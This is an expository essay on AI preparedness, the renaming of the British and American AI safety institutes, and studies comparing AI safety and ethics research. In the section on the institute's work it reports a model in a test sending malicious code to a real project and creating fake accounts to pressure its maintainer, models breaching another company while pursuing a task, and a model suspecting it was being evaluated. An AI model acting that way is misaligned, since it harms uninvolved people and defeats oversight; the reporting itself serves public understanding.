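Governments did hold some exercises. On 18 May 2026, a group of cyber experts from the G7 countries finished simulating a large cyberattack across their jurisdictions. In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 would also rehearse responses to AI risks to the financial system, though officials had set no date, as EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported. One worry is that AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Another is that many banks rely on the same few suppliers, so one incident can affect them all.

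American lawmakers had their own tabletop exercise in July, in which they had to decide how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. DiMolfetta (2026) describes it in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

The United States has also had a written plan for a major cyber emergency since 2016. The responsible agency released a draft of a new version in December 2024. Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the draft grades incidents from white (unconfirmed or insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives). Matthews still described the new version as a draft in November 2026, by which time experts were calling for more preparedness because AI let hackers outpace defenders.

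The two exercises and the plan all concern cyberattacks, which officials already knew how to rehearse. A war game with China as the attacker gives them little practice for Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, in which the trouble starts inside an American company without any attack.

In November, California and members of Congress did propose powers to shut AI systems down in that kind of emergency. None of these proposals had become law when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* came out on 23 November. It criticised them for not specifying what evidence would justify a shutdown, and pointed out that nobody had tested the controls. Wasil and colleagues had asked for agreed triggers two years earlier. A lack of government expertise may be a further obstacle. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening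 it* (2026) calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise.

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on AI companies' planning for the worst case. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which summarises that report, executives thought a cyberattack on banking or the internet was the most likely disaster, and practised responding to the anger of the public and of Washington afterwards. Such practice may be prudent for a company, but it would not restore the services an attack had disrupted.

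### Two forecasts, one recommendation

Two works from 2025 both recommend preparing for AI but disagree about almost everything it will bring, whereas people who plan for a hurricane broadly agree on what a hurricane is.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects arrive as slowly as institutions change. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Slides by Narayanan with the same title give the time scale as "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome and admit that they cannot be certain of it.

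*AI as Normal Technology* argues that policy on catastrophic risks should rest mainly on resilience. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary of the paper lists the four kinds it recommends: protection for democratic institutions and civil society, the technical and policy skills needed for good defences, measures that help however AI develops, and measures that make sense only if AI stays under human control. The paper rejects non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands as states try to do with nuclear weapons, because it considers this infeasible. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls non-proliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". The policy fails if one laboratory leaks, whereas a society with many separate defences can lose one and keep the rest.

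In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. The post announcing the paper adds that the forecast does not require AI to keep redesigning itself. Once AI can really stand in for human researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century's progress in a decade, even if developers stop adding computing power and improve their algorithms more slowly.

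In that time people would face many hard decisions, often difficult to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention new weapons of mass destruction, autocrats who rule with AI's help, a race for resources in space, and digital beings whose interests might matter morally. They argue that people should start preparing now because some decisions can't be put off until more capable AI can advise on them, and that "AGI preparedness" has to cover much more than alignment.

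Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor think a society can learn from the first harms, and that rules made too early will rest on bad guesses. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that waiting for the first harms means acting too late. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures are themselves dangerous and would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. This is their answer to the argument that governments should plan for the faster case because being late would be worse than being early.

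*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, among other theses. The group's forecasters expect a profound jump in AI's abilities within two to ten years. Better models alone do not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about how fast people and institutions change. Narayanan also wrote in his slides that, on catastrophic risks, "we have work to do but we're on track". That looked optimistic by late 2026, when America's new cyber plan was still a draft and there was no agreement on what would justify a shutdown.

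Some readers accept Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice without their forecast. A critic on LessWrong, in *AI is not normal technology*, thinks their policy conclusions may be correct precisely because AI is not normal, since a country facing fast-improving attackers cannot risk slowing its own defences. People can therefore call for "preparedness" or "resilience" without forecasting the pace of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor put their forecast into the word "normal", which they openly use as a description, a prediction and a recommendation at once. Advocates of preparation do share the weaker assumption that AI will keep getting more capable and spreading whatever any one developer does.

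### Ready to adopt

The word "preparedness" can even be used without implying that something bad is coming. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on their economies, publishes an AI Preparedness Index for 174 economies, in which a well-prepared country is one that can adopt AI smoothly. *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the IMF's note on the index's method, describes the focus as "AI adoption preparedness".

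The index averages four scores: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each score is itself an average of indicators, which the IMF rescales to between 0 and 1 with the formula (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest). For example, if the lowest country has 10 internet users per 100 people and the highest has 100, a country with 55 scores (55 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 0.5. Other indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post, science graduates, import tariffs and how freely employers can set wages.

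A few of the indicators would also help in a crisis, such as secure internet servers and the share of people with social protection. None measures whether anyone has a plan for a stolen model or has held a drill. Countries that are readier to adopt AI can also be more exposed to its risks. In *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, Melina (2024) writes for the IMF that wealthier economies tend to be better equipped for AI, but that AI could endanger 33 percent of jobs there, against 18 percent in low-income countries. A minister who promises to raise the country's "AI preparedness" may therefore mean readiness to adopt AI, readiness for an AI emergency, or both.

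### Does planning to cope give up too much?

The main objection to the wider sense of preparedness is that it treats the most important decision, whether to build a certain system at all, as already made. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, define adaptation as what society does while "holding fixed" which abilities exist and how they spread. The same objection applies to emergency planning in general.

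Preparation also shifts expense from AI developers to potential victims and taxpayers. In the phishing example, the arms manufacturer pays for the training, the warning software and the false documents, and taxpayers pay for the police. The developer whose model wrote the emails pays nothing unless a law makes it liable. Because developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, they have limited reason to spend on other people's defences, and the sums have been small. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Societal Resilience Fund of $2 million, and Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes resilience, and spending would rise considerably if much of that went to resilience.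 *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) takes a method for measuring a society's resilience and extends it to companies' contributions, which would at least make the imbalance visible.

The usual reply is that prevention and preparation complement each other. Bernardi and colleagues say this of their own proposal, which recommends that companies release advanced models in stages. Staged release limits how an ability spreads so that everyone else has time to adapt, and the delay is more useful if people spend it preparing. Wasil and colleagues' work suggests that emergency response also depends on prevention, since the government has few options left in an emergency if it did not protect the model weights beforehand.

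The reply is less convincing for Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat resilience and restriction partly as rivals. They warn that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions", such as non-proliferation, that are more onerous and less effective. On this view, resilience is a way to avoid restricting the technology, as the objection alleges. But they make a fair political point that governments find it easier to justify action against a few AI companies than changes across a whole society, so preparation may be the one neglected. Their argument is also only against drastic measures. A review of their essay in the legal journal Jotwell notes that it allows for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

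How far preparation can replace prevention depends on the harm. A bank can restore its records and a country can repeat an election, but nobody can recover from extinction, and preparing for an engineered pandemic still means accepting many deaths before vaccines arrive. For harms of that kind, the objection is largely right, and a plan with no way to stop a system from being built or released omits the important part.

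Britain tried to do both in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He had just confirmed that attackers, probably using AI tools, had struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits. Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) reports that Burnham proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department and four principles for AI, but would not commit to new laws. A government can quickly order a review of its own computers, but controlling what companies build requires legislation or a treaty, and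 Britain had neither ready.

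## Governments move from safety to security, 2025 and 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It still had that name in November 2026, when Andy Burnham, whom it advised, called for people to keep control of AI. The American AI Safety Institute, which dates from the same week as the British one, had changed its name twice by then.

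### Paris, February 2025

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, addressed an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. His subject was "AI opportunity". He added that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

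The dangers Vance saw were abroad. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused foreign adversaries of using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor speech. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces, and he promised to block them. Deseret News (2025) reports that he also called content moderation "authoritarian censorship" and refused to sign the summit's final statement. Britain did not sign either, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

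Vance declined to discuss "AI safety", the phrase used in the title of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. After a second meeting in Seoul, France called the Paris event the AI Action Summit. India, which co-hosted it, called the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Shivaram's *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, opened with the remark that the Paris summit was "becoming less and less about safety". The titles alone are weak evidence of that, since an action can be a safety measure and an impact can be harmful, but a host can use either word without putting any danger on the agenda.

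### Britain changes one word

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Vance's speech. The UK government gave its reason in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*: the name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

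Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the early government text that listed "biased outputs and reasoning" as relevant to safety. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the House of Commons that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. If the institute's scientists had never done much work on bias, the government was withdrawing a promise to address it without changing the institute's research.

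On the same day, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations". He said he had told it to test models from any country, "open or closed". He ended the letter by citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 to warn that risks might come not only from people who misuse models but also from "the models themselves", a source of risk that the word "security" does not suggest.

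Outsiders disagreed about whether the mandate had shrunk or grown. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by UKAuthority, thought the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Computing reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime, although those are also risks of AI. The OECD's directory entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), explains the new name by "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks".

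### The United States drops "safety" and then "artificial"

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated the same day, Lutnick complained that people had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. He also promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

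The new title contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the list of duties published by the US Department of Commerce is largely about security. CAISI was to:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- look for back doors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems;
- compare the abilities of American and adversary systems, and follow the state of international competition;
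- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The old institute's remit included privacy and workforce skills, which are not on this list. The last duty is more about trade than preventing harm.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Each described a different part of the change. Testing models for weapons knowledge and hacking continued, but accountability to the public disappeared from the stated purpose.

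In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order with "security" in its title, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order, as published in the Federal Register (2026), makes it American policy to harden computer systems against "external threats" and to stop adversaries from stealing American inventions. It also encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to an advanced model for 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts had specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

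Three months later, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His science adviser had 60 days to write a legal definition, Stanciuc reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Trump thought the word "artificial" undersold the technology. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's superior intelligence." Bostrom had used "superintelligence" for a machine that people might be unable to restrain, but Trump meant the word as praise. Along with the new name, he called for "tremendous self-regulation" by the industry.

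CAISI accordingly became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

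The center's officials were by then reporting informally to an office of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a claim by the news site The Information that three senior officials would move there. Critics feared that politicians might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center money. On 24 November, NIST, the center's parent agency, invited comments on a draft guide, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The guide is useful for testing "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it, but it does not show the public how any particular model performed.

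### An enemy, or a fault?

A government that treats AI as a matter of security defines harm as what an enemy or a criminal might do with AI, or with a stolen model. It sees that person as the cause of the harm. It considers a model controllable as long as the right people hold it, because the model presumably does what its holder wants. AI development as a whole looks like a contest the country has to win, so slowing down at home seems dangerous. The government defends itself by guarding the model's weights, testing for dangerous knowledge, strengthening computer networks and catching offenders.

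The response includes some secrecy, which is reasonable for tests of weapons knowledge. But outsiders cannot check secret findings, and officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment or please a company.

The security framing leaves out bias because bias usually involves no attacker. When a hiring program marks down a woman's application, for example, nobody has attacked her. The framing also tends to leave out accountability, since an investigator looking for an intruder has little reason to ask why the employer bought the program or whether the applicant can appeal.

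The security frame leaves out accidents, a more serious omission for people who otherwise like it. In the week of the British announcement, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that each of the harms Kyle had listed had "a clear perpetrator". It asked what would happen if an AI system malfunctioned while running a water supply, a power grid or a financial market. The institute's change of name would be hard to translate into Chinese, where *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security".

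One way to treat a system that works against its instructions as a security problem is to regard the model itself as the adversary, as Kyle's remark about "the models themselves" allows. The usual defences against intruders then apply, but they do not explain why the model disobeyed. OpenAI also had to ask that question after the Hugging Face breach.

The American list of duties mentions covert and malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems. An American model that deceived its American developer would be covered only if it counted among the "demonstrable risks". That category is open-ended, but the list's only examples are cybersecurity and weapons.

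### Protection at a price

People who worry about AI disobeying humans might still welcome the new names. Before the changes, some had feared that conservatives would dismiss AI safety as "woke AI". The Center for AI Policy noted that some people now thought "AI safety" included emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". It thought Americans could adopt the British name without losing much if their institute kept studying technical faults as well as misuse. On this view, testers who avoid disputes about speech and discrimination are more likely to keep their jobs when the government changes.

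The American case offers some support, since an administration whose vice president had mocked AI safety kept the institute under a new name. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to give the center a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But the center has not been well protected, as it has a small budget, no permanent director and no published test results. Nor can anyone know whether it would have fared worse under its old name.

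The drawback is clearer, since people who study discrimination had a claim to a place in both institutes under the 2023 mandates and lost it under the new ones. Kyle could point to other programmes in his department, but Lutnick's statement mentioned none.

### Andrew Ng's laptop

The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng was glad to hear Vance talk about opportunity, but wanted to replace "AI safety" with "responsible AI". Ng (2025) grants in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* that some uses of AI are harmful, such as fake pornography of real people, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive apps. He compares AI to a laptop, which people can use well or badly, and argues that nobody campaigns for "laptop safety" because the danger depends on the use.

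A badly built airplane, by contrast, is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot, so it makes sense to call the airplane itself unsafe. Ng thinks AI is more like a laptop because it is a general-purpose technology. He concludes that people should regulate their own conduct by not building harmful applications and discouraging harmful uses of good ones. He also thinks the Bletchley summit wasted time on science fiction and slowed down European AI without making anyone safer.

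The distinction is a good one, and a fair test for any AI system is whether it does harm even when a careful person uses it as intended. A program that sorts photographs normally doesn't, so Ng's term fits. The Hugging Face breach is closer to the airplane. OpenAI's staff made mistakes, but they had not asked the models to attack another company, and the break-in came from how the models pursued their task. Ng wrote in February 2025, when he had fewer such cases to consider.

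Ng's proposal and the security frame both place the cause of harm in the people who use AI, although the two sound quite different. Ng has careless developers and bad products in mind, so "responsible AI" keeps much of what AI ethicists had asked for, including attention to harms that involve no foreign enemy. Like "security," the term does not easily cover a system that ignores its user.

### Did the new name change the work?

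Any effect of the renaming is easier to look for at the British institute, because it has kept publishing. In early 2024 it sorted its tests into misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of developers' safeguards. The research agenda it issued after the renaming covers cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, autonomous systems, human influence and society's resilience, as well as safeguards, control and alignment.

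| Subject | As the AI Safety Institute | As the AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tested | Tested |
| Fraud and child abuse images | No dedicated team | Criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed as relevant to safety | Excluded |
| Influence on people's opinions | Listed as relevant to safety | Large experiments on persuasion |
| Systems that escape control | Studied | Studied, with more work on remedies |

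The AI Security Institute's website still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and lists alignment and control among the solutions it works on. One featured study, on hacking, found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, a smaller gap than through most of 2025. Another, published in *Science*, examines how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion can be used as a weapon, but it is also part of ordinary selling, so an institute concerned strictly with security might have left the subject to others.

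The institute's 2026 work on misaligned behaviour is the strongest evidence against reading its name narrowly. During a cybersecurity test the institute ran in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute examined the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often. When they asked the model about such an attack separately, it often called the attack harmful.

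*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published in December, describes a related problem that also involves no hostile person. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, as Bostrom worried in 2014.

The new name came with one real addition, the work on crime, and one exclusion, which may have made little difference in practice. Alignment research grew after the change, so "security" did not prevent it. That growth does not rule out an effect from the name, because models were also misbehaving more visibly, which would have given a body with any title more to study.

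### The letter of 29 November

The institute's most prominent warning so far is about loss of control. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November 2026, and the government published it the next day. They said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

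Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, gives the transcript, which includes the prime minister's four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, check how developers manage those risks.
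4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the end of the fourth principle is about security in the ordinary sense. The first is close to what researchers had called control or alignment, and the second and third resemble demands that AI ethicists had been making for years. But Burnham also had a conventional security problem, telling the committee that the country's cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

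The institute has little power to put the second and third principles into practice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that the institute cannot legally make a company hand over a model and depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Allies may have to wait for early access to models once governments regard it as a national asset.

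Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of independent AI testers and set the requirements for testing systems in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the role of a security research body and that politicians would have to widen its mandate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. Burnham has so far asked companies to cooperate, and the Prime Minister's Office says the institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

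He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, and describes it as a compact on "AI safety". In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) still praised the British government's leadership on "AI safety and security". The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio leads and many governments support, kept its title for its second edition in 2026. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, and only malicious use requires someone who intends harm. The AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat.

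## What studies show about the effect of the names on research and opinion

Britain's AI institute did much the same work after its name changed as before, but one case is not enough to tell whether names matter in general. Researchers have looked for broader evidence by counting thousands of papers and running experiments on the public.

Counting papers shows what work people do under each name, but not whether the name led them to do it. Suppose that papers on AI safety rarely mention race. Researchers may have avoided the subject because of the word "safety". Or researchers who care about race may have chosen to call their work ethics, in which case a different name would have changed little about the research. Finding out which is true requires an experiment that changes only the name.

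### What people study under each name

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. For ethics, they took the full proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an existing collection of 383 papers. They then added 1,397 papers by individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, MIRI and Britain's AI Security Institute. They left out blog posts, although safety researchers often discuss their newest work in them.

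The two researchers listed the risks and remedies that each field discusses. One then read all the titles and abstracts in random order and matched each paper with up to three entries. Ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, especially biased automated decisions. Safety papers dealt most often with badly designed or tested systems, such as those fitted too closely to one set of data.

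| | Mainly in ethics papers | Mainly in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | No way to appeal against an automated decision; management of workers by algorithm; unequal environmental damage | Tampering with the reward a system learns from; systems that improve themselves; models whose written reasoning misstates how they reached an answer | Decisions nobody can explain; unreliable benchmarks; weak governance; deliberate misuse |
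| Remedies | Involving the people affected; finding and reducing bias | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; tracing the computations inside it | Learning what people value; attacking a system to find its weaknesses; protecting data |

Ethicists and safety researchers often want different things even when they study the same topic. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethicists mostly want explanations of a system's decisions so that somebody can be held responsible for a failure, whereas safety researchers want them in order to prevent the failure. For the hospital program that ranked a dying man near the bottom of its list, an ethicist would want an explanation that his family could use, while a safety researcher would want one that showed the fault before the hospital switched the program on.

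Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures are becoming more alike. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If we picture each list as an arrow, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) are both arrows of length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0.

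For each year, they averaged the scores of every pair of one ethics paper and one safety paper, and found that the average rose over the period. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average ethics paper of the whole period, and each year's ethics papers with the average safety paper. Most of the change came from safety papers moving towards ethics.

Safety researchers may be taking up ethicists' concerns, but there are other explanations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Researchers in both fields also began studying chatbots as these became popular, and two abstracts about chatbots will resemble each other even if one concerns racial slurs and the other nerve gas.

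### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied working relationships among AI safety and ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 keywords, then used a language model to classify each paper by its main topic, which left 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

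The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety terms, such as "reward hacking", counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics terms, such as "racial bias", counted as pure ethics. About a tenth of the papers matched both and counted as mixed. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers combined.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking any two people who had written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. In this network, 83.1 percent of the links joined people on the same side.

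Roytburg and Miller also found that a few well-connected authors linked safety and ethics research. The best-connected 1 percent of authors accounted for 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. When they deleted the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within one side rose to 90.7 percent. They concluded that exchange between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

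Their own checks weaken this conclusion. When they shuffled the labels at random among the authors, the top 1 percent still accounted for 52.9 percent of the routes. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with a great many others, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

Another of their measures suggests one fairly tight group and one scattered group rather than two closed camps. Five or fewer links connect a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9 percent of cases, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. The figure is only 15 percent between two ethics authors and 23.6 percent between two safety authors, so by this measure ethicists are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

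### Where research on race appears

Some critics of AI safety say it overlooks harm to people who are already disadvantaged. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tested a version of this claim. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for all humanity. They expected to find that researchers treat harm to Black people as bias rather than as a safety issue, and they specified which results would prove them wrong.

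Their sample was 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second, more detailed reading removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. They deliberately used "safety" in the narrow sense common in AI companies' policies, which covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe involving highly capable systems.

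By this count, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), overtaking ethics, which had 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only as a detail of a dataset, and none named Black communities.

Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that dealt substantially with race. More than half appeared at three ethics conferences, which published 2.5 percent of the whole sample. Only three of the 254 abstracts described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several papers reported that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethical problem.

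Almost three quarters of the safety papers in the study were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 dealt mainly with subjects linked to catastrophe: biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming by models, or ways of controlling a model that may be working against its operators. Conferences give an incomplete picture of such work, because AI companies and institutes publish much of it themselves.

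### "Partly true by construction"

Silva and Oduro found that race research counts as ethics, but they acknowledge that this is "partly true by construction". They had instructed the language model to class papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems.

They offer three other measures that they say do not depend on these labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where research on race appears. Where the research appears is the most convincing measure, since a conference's name is a matter of record. How often safety papers mention race does depend on the labels, because the definition decides which papers are safety papers. The vocabulary measure may depend on them a little, because the language model already had a paper's class available when it judged the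 vocabulary. A second language model's judgments of vocabulary differed from the first's in 11 cases. One of the authors checked these cases and agreed with the first model every time.

Part of the growth in safety research also comes from how the categories are defined. Research on attacking image-recognition programs counts as reliability, while research on attacking chatbots counts as safety. As researchers moved from images to chatbots, the same kind of work began to count as safety.

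Silva and Oduro show how much definitions matter by comparing their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers that appear in both studies. They classify 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27 percent of the safety papers as safety. Most of the remaining safety papers count as reliability or general machine learning. A statement about "AI safety research" in one study may therefore be false of most of the papers given that label in the other.

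The results in *Mind the Gap!* also follow partly from how the study labels authors, although Roytburg and Miller do not say so. If two people write a paper together about reward hacking, its keywords count towards both of their labels, which makes them more likely to be placed on the same side. By the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written together, because the joint paper would have given at least one of them a keyword from the other side. The 16.9 percent of links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom the study placed on one side or the other, and about half of the 4,564 authors were mixed.

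Shuffling the labels cannot reveal this problem, because it breaks the link between an author's label and the papers used to assign it. A better test would label people by something other than their joint work, such as what they published before they met.

Even so, some of the separation is probably real. In a survey of 93 researchers, Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines less than the other groups did. But 77 of the 93 said they belonged to more than one area of research. That figure may be unusually high because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together.

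Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by where they came from, which can affect the results. They counted every paper at FAccT or AIES as ethics, including papers on how to get round a chatbot's safeguards, so some of the overlap they found may be safety research presented at an ethics conference. On the safety side, they removed those of the 35 organisations' papers that were not about AI safety. This might have excluded a study of racial bias by one of these organisations, and its absence would then have looked like a lack of interest among safety researchers.

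Silva and Oduro's figures are also relevant to the drift of safety towards ethics. If safety researchers were taking up ethicists' concerns, more of their abstracts should mention harm to people or social groups. The share was 10.6 percent in 2020–2022 and only 11.3 percent in 2023–2025. The two studies define safety differently, so this does not refute the drift, but it makes the more mundane explanations more likely.

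### Does talk of extinction distract people?

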